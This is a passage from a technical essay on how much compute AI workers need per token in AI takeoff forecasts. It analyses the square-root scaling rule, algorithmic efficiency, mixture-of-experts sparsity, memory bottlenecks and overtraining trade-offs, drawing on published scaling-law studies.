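where C_I is the inference compute assigned to the task and R_i is the compute one worker needs, both per year. The minimum for R_i is 10^(γ₀ + γ₁i), where i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. By default the easiest task takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, and the hardest takes 9 orders of magnitude more, or 10²⁴.

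Over a year, 10²⁴ FLOP averages about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is twice Davidson's figure for a human-equivalent worker, so the two models' figures for the hardest work are close. Their figures for easy work differ much more. The bottom of GATE's range is about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, while the first fifth of tasks in Davidson's model need AI that runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

GATE has no setting for the exponent that relates running compute to training compute, but users can calculate it. If the training requirements of the easiest and hardest tasks are S orders of magnitude apart, the exponent is 9/S. This gives 0.75 when S is 12, 0.5 when S is 18, and 0.45 when S is 20. Users who change the training requirement for full automation also change the exponent, unless they change γ₁ too.

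The minimum also assumes that developers overtrain as far as they can, so it is the least compute a model could need to run, not what a model of the best size for its training compute would need. Comparing it directly with the square-root rule therefore makes GATE's AI workers seem to need too little compute.

The exponent in GATE, like the one in the Full Takeoff Model, describes how compute requirements differ between tasks. Training a larger model that can do harder work does not increase the compute needed for easy tasks, because a small model can still do them. Applying the square-root rule to the newest and largest model, then using the result for every AI worker, implies that this model does every task.

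### Models in which running cost matters less

The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will automate AI research. It estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to automate all coding, and what share of coding tasks AI can do at each lower level. It then combines human and AI work into a total for coding labour. The model uses an assumed split of company compute between training, experiments and running AI coders instead of solving for the best split.

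*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa's 2026 note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. Kwa says the original model assumes that AI does automated tasks somewhat faster than human coders at first and speeds up over time. If larger AI models need more compute per token, AI coders can speed up as the models grow only if the supply of chips or the efficiency of running the models grows faster than the compute needed per token.

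In Kwa's simpler version, the compute needed to run an AI does not affect the result. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the amount of human labour, C the amount of compute and S the efficiency of algorithms. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets L/(1−f) of human labour. Each automated task gets CS/f of AI labour. Kwa assumes that AI labour is never the bottleneck, so CS/f drops out and the speed of research depends on L/(1−f) and C.

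This is reasonable for most of the period he studies. AI labour does not hold up the work as long as CS/f is at least L/(1−f), which requires at least f/(1−f) AI workers for each human researcher. At 99 percent automation, that is 99 AI workers per researcher, so a field with 10,000 researchers would need about a million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million in 2025 on tasks AI could already do, so an error of a factor of three in the compute per token would make little difference.

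The assumption is harder to defend close to full automation. At 99.9999 percent automation, where Kwa ends his simulations, each human researcher would need about a million AI workers to keep up, and 10,000 researchers would need 10 billion. The compute needed to run AI could then limit the speed of research again.

### What better algorithms do to running cost

Suppose a new algorithm lets developers train an equally capable model with half the compute. How this changes the compute needed to run the model depends on how the algorithm saves training compute. The loss formula from the previous section covers three simple cases.

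- If the model can learn as much from half as many tokens, the best number of parameters for that ability stays the same. Training costs half as much and running costs the same.
- If the model can do as well with half as many parameters, both training and running cost half as much.
- If the saving comes equally from both, the model needs 1/√2 times as many parameters and 1/√2 times as many tokens. Training costs half as much, and the running cost falls by a factor of √2.

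These results compare models of equal ability, but forecasters usually want to know how much compute it takes to run the newest and most capable model, which also depends on how the developer uses the savings. Let C be physical training compute, S the total improvement in training efficiency since a base year, and SC effective compute. If α and β are equal and developers always choose the best model size for their compute budget, the newest model's compute per token grows as √(SC) when all the savings are in data, as √C when they are split equally, and as √(C/S) when they are all in parameters.

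As noted earlier, better algorithms do not by themselves increase the compute needed to run a model per token. An exception is an algorithm that lets a developer get more out of each training token. The best use of the same training compute is then a larger model trained on fewer tokens, and the larger model takes more compute to run.

Kwa's figures show how much this matters. In them, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and algorithmic efficiency grows 5-fold a year as of January 2026. The table applies both rates to the newest model and also shows the effect if they lasted four years.

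| What the algorithms save | Running cost at equal ability when training cost halves | Newest model's cost per token after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens only | unchanged | 3.6× | 169× |
| Tokens and parameters equally | falls by √2 | 1.6× | 6.8× |
| Parameters only | halves | 0.72× | 0.27× |

If the stock of chips and the number of tokens per worker are fixed, the number of AI workers after four years differs by a factor of 625 between the top and bottom rows. This is far more than the disagreement among the published Chinchilla exponents.

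The main takeoff models make the most favourable assumption about the compute needed to run an AI of a given ability. Kwa explicitly assumes that training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate. GATE uses one stock of effective compute for both training and running AI, and Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension. Davidson notes that the two kinds of efficiency could grow at different rates, for example if a new algorithm reduced only training compute, but his report does not separate them.

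In Davidson's model, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to run an AGI far more than the square-root rule implies. Suppose algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient as in 2020. An AGI that would have taken 10³⁶ FLOP to train then takes 10³² physical FLOP, and the compute needed to run it falls from 10¹⁷ to 10¹³ FLOP/s. The square-root rule, applied to 10³² physical FLOP, gives 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second. That is about 1,800 times Davidson's figure, up from 18 times before the improvement, because under the rule the compute needed to run the AGI falls by a factor of only 100.

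The evidence behind Davidson's rate of software progress doesn't settle which is right. He relied mainly on research into how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition had fallen. He halved the observed rate because progress towards AGI might be slower, then used the halved rate for both training and running. A fall in training compute doesn't show how much of the saving came from smaller models.

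Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that better algorithms would keep the price of a token about flat depends on the same favourable assumption. If the savings come only from parameters, compute per token stays flat when algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate as physical training compute, and falls when efficiency grows faster, as in Kwa's figures. If the savings come equally from data and parameters, no rate of algorithmic progress keeps compute per token flat while developers keep scaling up training at the best ratio of data to parameters.

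Compute per token can also rise while the price per token stays flat, because chips get cheaper. Davidson estimates that FLOP per dollar has recently doubled about every three years. At that rate, a token whose price stays the same for three years could use twice as much compute by the end, even if the seller's margin does not change. The worker formula uses FLOP per token, so a forecaster who starts from prices has to adjust for cheaper chips before counting workers.

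## Correcting for sparse architectures

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. A forecaster who put all 671 billion into the 2N formula would overestimate its compute per token by a factor of 18. Counting only active parameters avoids that error, but the forecaster also needs to know how many active parameters a developer will choose for a given training budget, and whether that number still grows as the square root of training compute.

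### How a layer routes a token

A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block of a dense model, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In most blocks, a mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of alternative networks, called experts, and a router that selects among them. Routing a token takes five steps.

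1. The token arrives from attention as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width.
2. The router has one row of d parameters for each expert. It multiplies the list by each row and adds up the products, which gives every expert a score.
3. The router keeps the K experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
4. Each of the K experts processes the list and produces a new list of the same length.
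5. The layer scales the K scores so that they sum to one, multiplies each expert's output by its score, and adds the results.

The next block has its own router and experts. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) describe two common additions in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. One is a shared expert that processes every token. The other is a correction for routers that send most tokens to a few experts. During training, software adds a bonus to the scores of underused experts. The router uses this bonus to choose experts, but not to weight their outputs.

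Chips do no arithmetic for experts that a token skips, so compute per token scales with the number of active parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) describes models in which each block has 4d² attention parameters and 9d² parameters per expert, where d is the model's width. Each token uses one expert, so 13d² parameters are active in each block. A block with 32 experts has 292d² parameters in total, about 22 times the active count. The router adds negligible compute as long as the number of experts is small compared with d.

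The usual estimates therefore still work if N means active parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared 6 × active parameters × tokens with a detailed FLOP count for texts of 2,048 tokens and found the two close at every level of sparsity. As with dense models, the estimate is too low for long texts, and skipping experts doesn't reduce the compute that attention adds. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, tested designs at 8,192 tokens that needed between 7 and 17 training FLOP per active parameter per token, rather than the estimated 6.

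### Active size at constant sparsity

For the same training compute, the best sparse model has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. Extra experts let the model store more of what it learns without using more compute per token, so it continues to benefit from additional text for longer.

Abnar's team tested this at seven levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 98 percent of experts inactive, and at five training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best model at higher sparsity had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a loss formula to over 280 runs with between 1 and 32 experts. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their formula gives a best active size of 1.7 billion parameters for a dense model and 0.67 billion for one with 32 experts, so the dense model needs 2.5 times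 as much compute per token. At 10²² FLOP, the sizes are 18.8 and 12.2 billion, and the dense model needs only 1.5 times as much.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the saving from sparsity grows with scale. The team, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, used the same data to train dense models and sparse models with about 8 percent of their experts active. Their fits give a saving of 1.5-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and, if the trend holds that far, 2.2-fold at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

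The table shows how fast the best compute per token grows in each set of experiments. Ludziejewski's exponents follow from the coefficients of the paper's fitted formula. Tian and Wan measure a model's size by its training compute per token. This is about three times its inference compute per token, so the exponent is the same for training and inference.

| Experiments | Share of experts active | Exponent | Rise in compute per token when training compute rises 10,000-fold |
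|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | all (dense) | 0.54 | 148× |
| Tian and colleagues | about 8 percent | 0.51 | 109× |
| Wan and colleagues | 8 of 288 | 0.54 | 150× |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | all (dense) | 0.52 | 120× |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 0.63 | 331× |

The 0.63 is the least reliable of these. Ludziejewski's largest run with 32 experts used only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so even the comparison at 10²⁰ is an extrapolation. If the formula is extended further, the saving disappears at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the size of recent training runs. Abnar's team also found that the best active size falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets, which agrees with Tian. However, the loss formula that Sarkar's team fitted implies an exponent of about 0.66 when 95 percent of parameters are inactive, although they warn that their data don't determine the relevant coefficient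 on its own.

None of these exponents is below 0.5, so a forecaster who expects sparsity to stay constant should keep the exponent at 0.5 or a little higher, and lower only the overall level of compute per token. If the reference model is already sparse, its compute per token includes the saving from sparsity, and no further correction is needed.

These comparisons hold training compute constant. Takeoff models often estimate instead how much compute an AI of a given ability needs, and the saving is larger by that measure. Tian's team trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had a slightly lower final loss and did slightly better on tests, with about a seventh of the compute per token. It had 17.5 billion parameters in total, almost three times as many as the dense model.

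Equal loss doesn't always mean equal ability, though. Abnar's team found that models with the same loss did about equally well on most kinds of test, regardless of sparsity, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The team suggests that such tasks may depend on how much computation a model does per token. If so, a forecast based on loss would overestimate what sparse AI workers can do.

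### When sparsity rises with scale

Sparsity can lower the exponent only if it keeps rising as training compute grows. Let a be the share of experts that are active. If the best active size is proportional to a^q × C^p, and developers reduce a in proportion to C^(−s), then compute per token grows as

C^(p − qs)

With constant sparsity, s is zero and the exponent is p. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) draws a similar theoretical distinction between cases where adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and cases where it changes the exponents.

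The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives a way to estimate q. According to its reading of one of Abnar's charts, the best sparse model trains on about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one when 1 in 8 experts is active, and about 6 times as many when 1 in 32 is. For a fixed amount of training compute, active size is inversely proportional to the square root of tokens per active parameter, so it falls 1.7-fold in the first case and 2.4-fold in the second. Both are close to the fourth root of the ratio of total to active experts, so q is about one quarter. Ludziejewski's figures give about the same q at 10²⁰ FLOP and half that at 10²².

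With q at one quarter and p at one half, suppose training compute rises 10,000-fold while developers go from 1 active expert in 8 to 1 in 32. Compute per token then rises 71-fold instead of 100-fold, equivalent to an exponent of 0.46. To lower the exponent to 0.375, developers would have to go from 1 in 8 to 1 in 800. Active parameters would then grow 32-fold and total parameters about 3,200-fold, so the memory needed to hold the model would grow almost as fast as training compute.

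The experiments don't show that developers gain from a steady rise of this kind when FLOP are the only constraint. In Tian's runs, the sparsest setting tried, with 0.8 percent of experts active, had the lowest loss at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sarkar's fitted loss also keeps falling as sparsity increases, up to the edge of the data at about 98 percent of parameters inactive. If the sparsest available model is always best, the best choice doesn't depend on the training budget, and sparsity will rise only when hardware and software make sparser models practical.

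If memory is fixed, the best sparsity falls as training compute grows. A model with a fixed memory limit can use extra training compute only by activating more of its parameters or training for longer. Ludziejewski's team calculated the best number of experts for a model on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It is at least 32 for a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, then falls to 16 at 10²², 8 at 10²³ and 1 (a dense model) at 10²⁴. With eight such chips, the best number is at least 32 up to 10²³ FLOP and 16 at 10²⁴.

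Abnar's team also report that when the total number of parameters is fixed, the best sparsity falls as compute increases. In their closing discussion they say that it rises, but their results support a fall, because they found that dense models do better below a certain total size and that this size grows with the compute budget.

The trend can reverse if the total number of parameters also grows. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, reports, based on 446 experiments, that the best share of parameters to activate falls as total size increases. To use an exponent below one half, a forecaster therefore has to assume that memory and the links between chips will improve fast enough for models to keep getting sparser.

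Forecasters should also check how a source defines sparsity. Abnar's team counts inactive experts, while Sarkar's counts inactive parameters. Sarkar's measure gives a lower figure for the same model because attention parameters are always active. The two measures can also follow different trends. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best share of compute to give experts rather than attention rises with training compute. If developers follow this finding, experts will make up more of the model, and the active share of parameters will fall even when the router keeps selecting the same share of experts.

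### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked case

DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, training compute was

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The dense rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives √(C/120), or about 165 billion parameters, for this training budget. DeepSeek-V3 has about 4.5 times fewer active parameters, so it needs 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token instead of 3.3 × 10¹¹.

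Sparsity explains only part of this gap. DeepSeek trained the model on 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the dense ratio. For the same training compute, that means fewer active parameters by a factor of 4.5, the square root of 20. A sparse model needs some of those extra tokens to make the best use of its training compute. The rest are overtraining, which DeepSeek could also have done with a dense model.

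The split of this gap between sparsity and overtraining depends on which experiments we extrapolate. *Slowdown After 2028* likens DeepSeek-V3 to the case with 1 in 32 experts active, where the best ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter, 6 times the dense ratio of 20. A model trained at that ratio with DeepSeek's compute would have 68 billion active parameters. On this estimate, sparsity reduces compute per token 2.4-fold and overtraining reduces it another 1.8-fold. But the post's preferred dense ratio is 40, which Meta reported for its Llama 3 models, and this raises the best sparse ratio to 240. The best sparse model would then have 48 billion active parameters, and overtraining would reduce compute per token only 1.3-fold.

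Tian's formula gives about 99 billion active parameters at this budget, so overtraining would account for a factor of 2.7 in the gap. That factor is probably too high, because the formula is for models with about 8 percent of experts active and DeepSeek-V3 is sparser. Under Ludziejewski's formula, overtraining would account for the whole gap, since the saving from sparsity disappears before this scale. All of these are long extrapolations, because DeepSeek-V3's training used over 3,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in Abnar's experiments and about 10,000 times as much as the largest runs behind Tian's formula.

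A forecaster can use the factor of 4.5 without knowing the size of each component, as long as nothing else in the forecast corrects for overtraining. Adding a separate correction for overtraining would count the same tokens twice.

Sparse models also run short of text sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 240 tokens per active parameter would need 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets it cites have 36 and 40 trillion, and it assumes that up to about five passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, which gives up to 200 trillion. A developer limited to 200 trillion tokens could still use all the training compute, but only on a model with twice as many active parameters, so each token would take twice as much compute. If the supply of text then stopped growing, any further training compute would have to go into active parameters, and compute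 per token would grow in proportion to training compute, with an exponent of 1 instead of one half. Using artificial text or making more passes over existing text would reduce this effect.

### Memory and the limits of counting FLOP

A skipped expert needs no arithmetic, but it still has to be in memory because the next token may use it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 1,340 gigabytes, so they need at least 17 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights of a dense model with 37 billion parameters take up 74 gigabytes and fit on one such chip.

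Chips also have to read parameters from memory at each step of generation. Operators generate the next token for many users together, in a batch, so that the chips can read the parameters once for all of them. This helps less with sparse models, because different tokens go to different experts. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts and the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 100 tokens uses about 96 percent of the experts, but each expert processes only about 3 tokens on average. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model to do a small amount of arithmetic.

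We can estimate the batch size at which reading parameters stops being the bottleneck. Suppose a chip can do 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Each parameter takes up two bytes and needs two FLOP per token, so a dense model needs a batch of about 300 tokens before arithmetic takes as long as reading. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters to read as it uses for any one token, so it needs a batch of about 5,400 tokens.

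In a batch of 300, each token from DeepSeek-V3 would take about four times as long as one from the dense model with 165 billion parameters, although it needs 4.5 times fewer FLOP. The two models would be equally fast at a batch of about 1,200, and DeepSeek-V3 would reach its full 4.5-fold speed advantage at about 5,400. This calculation leaves out the time needed to send tokens between the chips that hold different experts.

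A forecaster projecting millions of AI workers can usually assume batches this large, since 5,400 workers could share one copy of the model and a million would need fewer than 200 copies. The assumption fails if a small organisation runs its own model or if the workers are spread across many specialised models. Each worker also needs its own store of intermediate results for the text it has processed so far. Chips must read each store separately, so larger batches don't reduce the amount of this data read per worker, and with long texts the stores can fill the memory before the batch is large enough. In these cases a forecaster who counts only FLOP will project too many workers for a given budget.

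A sparse model doesn't have to take up more memory than the dense model it replaces. Ludziejewski's team trained dense and sparse models with 1.1 billion total parameters each, using the same training compute. The sparse model with four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model and needed 61 percent fewer FLOP per token. Wan's team found that the range of designs with nearly the lowest loss widens as training compute grows, so developers of large models have some freedom to choose a design that is easier to run.

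Hardware also limits how sparse a model developers can train. They usually choose the architecture from a scaling law and then tune it for their chips, an approach that Sarkar's team attributes to the makers of Kimi K2, another large sparse model. The team instead chose the architecture and tuned it for the hardware at the same time, for four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days. Considering FLOP alone, the best design at a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP had 98.5 percent of its parameters inactive. But sparser designs use less of the chips' capacity, and beyond 96 percent the servers could no longer deliver that many useful FLOP in five days. When the team let each design train on as many tokens as it could process in five days, a less sparse model had the lowest predicted loss. These results are about training, not everyday use, but a model has to be trained before anyone can run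 it, so the same limits slow the rise in sparsity that an exponent below one half would require.

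## Correcting for overtraining

A developer trains a model once, but the model uses compute on every token it later reads or writes. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter leaves out that later compute. When a model will be heavily used, training a smaller one on more tokens takes less compute overall. This is why Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

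### Minimising lifetime compute

Let I be the number of tokens a model processes over its working life. Each takes 2N FLOP, so training and running the model together take

6ND + 2NI

The developer wants the smallest total for a given loss. Making the model 1 percent smaller cuts both terms by 1 percent, but the developer then has to train on more tokens to keep the loss the same, which raises the first term. The total is lowest where the saving equals the extra cost:

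αA/N^α = (1 + I/(3D)) × βB/D^β

With I = 0, this is the Chinchilla condition. If α and β are equal, it gives

R = R₀ × (1 + I/(3D))^(1/α)

R₀ is the best ratio for training alone, about 20 for a dense model and higher for a sparse one. A token takes three times as much compute in training as in use, so I/(3D) is the compute spent running the model divided by the compute spent training it.

Suppose the two are equal, so that I = 3D, and take α = 0.35. The bracket is then 2, and 2^(1/0.35) is about 7.2, so R rises from 20 to about 145. For the same training compute, inference compute per token is inversely proportional to the square root of R, so it falls by a factor of about 2.7.

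That smaller model is slightly worse than the Chinchilla model it replaces. To reach the same loss, the developer needs 1.4 times the training compute, and the compute per token then falls by a factor of only 2.3. The table gives both comparisons, with α = β = 0.35 and R₀ = 20.

| Tokens served per training token (I/D) | Tokens per parameter (R) | Cut in cost per token, same training compute | Cut in cost per token, same loss | Training compute needed for the same loss |
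|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.06× |
| 3 | 145 | 2.7× | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| 9 | 1,050 | 7.2× | 3.8× | 3.6× |
| 18 | 5,200 | 16× | 4.9× | 11× |

The third column applies to takeoff models that start from a training budget, while models that start from the ability an AI must have should use the last two columns together. A forecaster who applies the larger cut in running compute without adding the extra training compute will project too many AI workers too early.

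The D in these formulas is the number of tokens the developer actually trains on. It depends on I, so anyone who starts from an estimate of demand has to solve for D numerically. A developer that serves 3D tokens serves 9.6 times as many as a Chinchilla model of the same loss would have been trained on.

### Level or exponent

If I/D is the same for every generation of models, R is constant, and overtraining lowers inference compute per token by a constant factor without changing the exponent. If the reference model is overtrained to the same degree, its compute per token already includes this reduction.

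I/D stays constant if developers keep splitting compute between training and running in the same proportion. A developer that trains a model for four months and then runs it on the same chips for a year spends three times as much compute on running as on training. That makes I = 9D, for which the formula gives about 1,050 tokens per parameter. The same schedule on a cluster 100 times larger gives the same ratio. A forecast that converts a whole training cluster into AI workers for a year while keeping R at 20 therefore assumes that the developer chose a wasteful model.

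Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect a fairly stable split of compute between training and inference. The argument depends on a substitution slope, the percentage by which training compute must rise to save 1 percent of inference compute at unchanged performance. Suppose the slope is 1 and a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. With ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute, it would get the same performance from 20 units instead of 101. In general, total compute is lowest when the ratio of inference to training compute equals the slope. Epoch AI takes the slope to be near 1 and concludes that labs should use comparable amounts for each.

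The loss formula leads to the same condition, because the slope at the model size that minimizes total compute is I/(3D). The slope rises with overtraining, from zero at the Chinchilla size, where a slightly smaller model takes almost no extra compute to train, to 1 at 145 tokens per parameter and 6 at about 5,200. If demand grows faster than training, overtraining alone won't bring compute back to an even split between training and inference. Epoch AI also relies on other techniques, such as having a model make several attempts, and acknowledges that the known ones could run out.

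Suppose I/D rises from 3 to 9 while training compute grows 10,000-fold. R then rises from 145 to 1,050, and cost per token rises 37-fold instead of 100-fold, equivalent to an exponent of 0.39. For cost per token to rise only 37-fold again over the next 10,000-fold increase, I/D would have to reach 21 and R about 7,600. An exponent this low can't last for many generations, because the required ratios soon exceed any that researchers have tested.

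I/D could also fall. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) model a monopolist that chooses N, D and the number of tokens to sell to maximise revenue minus compute costs. They set model quality to the smaller of aN^α and bD^β, so data beyond a fixed ratio adds nothing. Under this assumption overtraining never raises profit, and the square-root rule holds by construction. They defend the assumption by calculating that the Chinchilla law has an elasticity of substitution of 0.76, where anything below 1 means that parameters and data work best together. But their own formula has an elasticity of zero, and overtraining is worthwhile under the Chinchilla law because its elasticity is above zero.

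Their demand side is more informative. The amount buyers will pay rises at most in proportion to quality, and quality grows roughly as N^0.3, so the number of tokens sold grows no faster than N^0.3. Training tokens grow in proportion to N, so I/D falls as models get larger. If the firm were free to overtrain, R would therefore move back towards R₀ and the exponent would be above one half. This result depends on a fixed pool of customers, whereas most takeoff models assume that better AI takes over more and more of the economy's work.

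Hao and Merrill also conclude that training compute is growing faster than the most profitable rate, but they compare growth in FLOP with growth in dollars. Training compute has grown about 5-fold a year in FLOP, while the most profitable rate under their default assumption about demand is about 4.1-fold a year in dollars. They put the improvement in FLOP per dollar at 1.37-fold a year, so spending has grown by about 3.6-fold a year, which is below the most profitable rate.

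### What the long training runs found

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, by Nikhil Sardana and colleagues at the software company Databricks, minimises the same lifetime total without assuming that α and β are equal. A model that matches a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and serves 10¹¹ tokens should be only slightly smaller, with 6 billion parameters, and train on 1.18 times the data. The changes are larger with heavier use. A model that matches a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and serves 10¹³ tokens should have 13.6 billion parameters and train on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28 percent of total FLOP.

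That saving depends on how many tokens per parameter the 30-billion-parameter model is trained on. The team used the original Chinchilla constants, and its figures imply about 1.6 trillion training tokens, or more than 50 per parameter. If the model were trained on 20 per parameter instead, and α = β = 0.35, the model of equal loss needing the least total compute would have about 12 billion parameters, and the saving would be more than 40 percent.

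Minimising dollars instead of FLOP favours even smaller models if chips run less efficiently when generating text than in training. Sardana's team assumed that chips deliver 50 percent of their rated speed in training and 1 percent in generation. On those assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model serving 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3 percent more FLOP than the model that minimises FLOP, but costs 36 percent more than the model that minimises dollars. An operator running many AI workers in large batches would get much more than 1 percent of the rated speed, and would save less by using a smaller model. Speed also depends on more than parameter count. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) found that response times can differ up to 3.5-fold between models of the same size.

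All of this assumes that the loss formula still works far from 20 tokens per parameter. To test it, Sardana's team trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 1,000, the highest ratio tested, for the larger ones. Scores on a broad set of tests improved along with the loss. But the gains came more slowly than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicts, so forecasts based on ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra data.

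The refitted coefficients are harder to use. When α and β differ, cost per token at equal training compute falls by a factor of (1 + I/(3D))^(1/(α+β)). With equal spending on training and running, that factor is 2.6 using the corrected Chinchilla exponents and 5.2 using the exponents fitted to all 47 runs (α = 0.18 and β = 0.24). But the 47-run coefficients also imply a best ratio for training alone of only about 3 tokens per parameter for a budget of 10²² FLOP, although the team's own runs below 20 tokens per parameter used compute less efficiently. The team also found that none of its fitted curves matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model, and concluded that the formula isn't flexible enough to cover small and large models together.

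Part of the difficulty is statistical. If every training run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the parameter term and the data term of the loss shrink together, and a fit can't tell them apart. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, trained about 1,900 small models to measure how much this worsens predictions. In 97.3 percent of comparisons, fits to runs that varied size and data independently predicted new models better than fits to runs on a set of fixed ratios. In 13 of the 24 published sets of experiments they checked, the ratios were not spread widely enough to separate the two terms well. They think Sardana's wide sweep should avoid this problem, which suggests that the error there comes from the formula itself. A forecaster can reasonably use a cut of about 2.7 for equal spending and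 treat 5 as an outer case.

### How far the trade can go

More data can make up for only a limited reduction in model size. As D grows without limit, the data term of the loss disappears, but the parameter term stays. With α = β = 0.35, the smallest model that can match a Chinchilla model's loss has 2^(−1/0.35), or 14 percent, of its parameters, so cost per token can fall by at most a factor of 7.2.

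This conflicts with a common rule of thumb, given by Villalobos and Atkinson, that a developer can match Chinchilla with a tenth of the inference compute by using 100 times as much training compute. Under the formula above, 100 times the training compute cuts inference compute only 6.2-fold and takes about 77,000 tokens per parameter. Their summary table gives a smaller maximum saving of 0.7 orders of magnitude (5-fold) for 1.2 orders of magnitude (16-fold) more training compute. They stop there because they count only the range in which cutting inference compute by 1 percent takes less than 6 percent more training compute. The last row of the table above, where the slope is 6, shows nearly the same saving for 11 times the training compute. Forecasters should use the 5-fold limit.

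Harm de Vries proposed a tighter limit in 2023. According to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, he held that a model smaller than about 30 percent of the Chinchilla size could not match the Chinchilla model's loss, however much data it was trained on. Sardana's team found no evidence for such a minimum, because loss kept falling in every long training run. But loss can keep falling without ever reaching a given target, and the formula the team fitted also implies a minimum size. In the simplified version used here, a model at 30 percent of the Chinchilla size can reach the same loss with 2.5 times the training compute.

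Developers may run out of text sooner. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a dense model needs 110 trillion training tokens at R = 145, compared with 41 trillion at R = 20. *Slowdown After 2028* estimated the usable supply at up to about 200 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. A developer would reach that limit at about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with R = 145, and at 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with R = 20. Beyond that limit, the exponent rises to 1, as it does for sparse models that run out of text, and the developer gradually loses the savings from overtraining.

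A developer could also choose not to train a larger model. In the version of Hao and Merrill's theory with a fixed supply of data, the firm chooses a model size that suits the data and keeps it when hardware improves, so its training spending falls as chips get cheaper. In a forecast, training compute and compute per token would then both level off, and the number of AI workers would grow with the stock of chips.

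### Harm to later training

A developer still has to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo-1B, taken from different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining always did better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. In smaller controlled experiments, the same change to the parameters did more damage the longer the model had trained.

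The harm to OLMo-1B appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. The team did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. A ratio of 145 is well below both. If the harm depends on the number of tokens per parameter, which these two models can't establish, it would affect only very heavily overtrained models.

Developers may also be able to avoid some of this harm. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the common practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model in a state where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. They found that fine-tuning with a low learning rate preserves more of what the model knew. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports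 that a training method designed to avoid such states delays the harm. Using a higher peak learning rate and lowering it over a shorter final period also helps, even when this makes the pretraining loss slightly worse. But a developer who accepts a worse loss gives up part of the gain from the extra tokens, so judging by pretraining loss alone makes extreme ratios look somewhat better than they are.

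### Choosing the ratio together with repeated attempts

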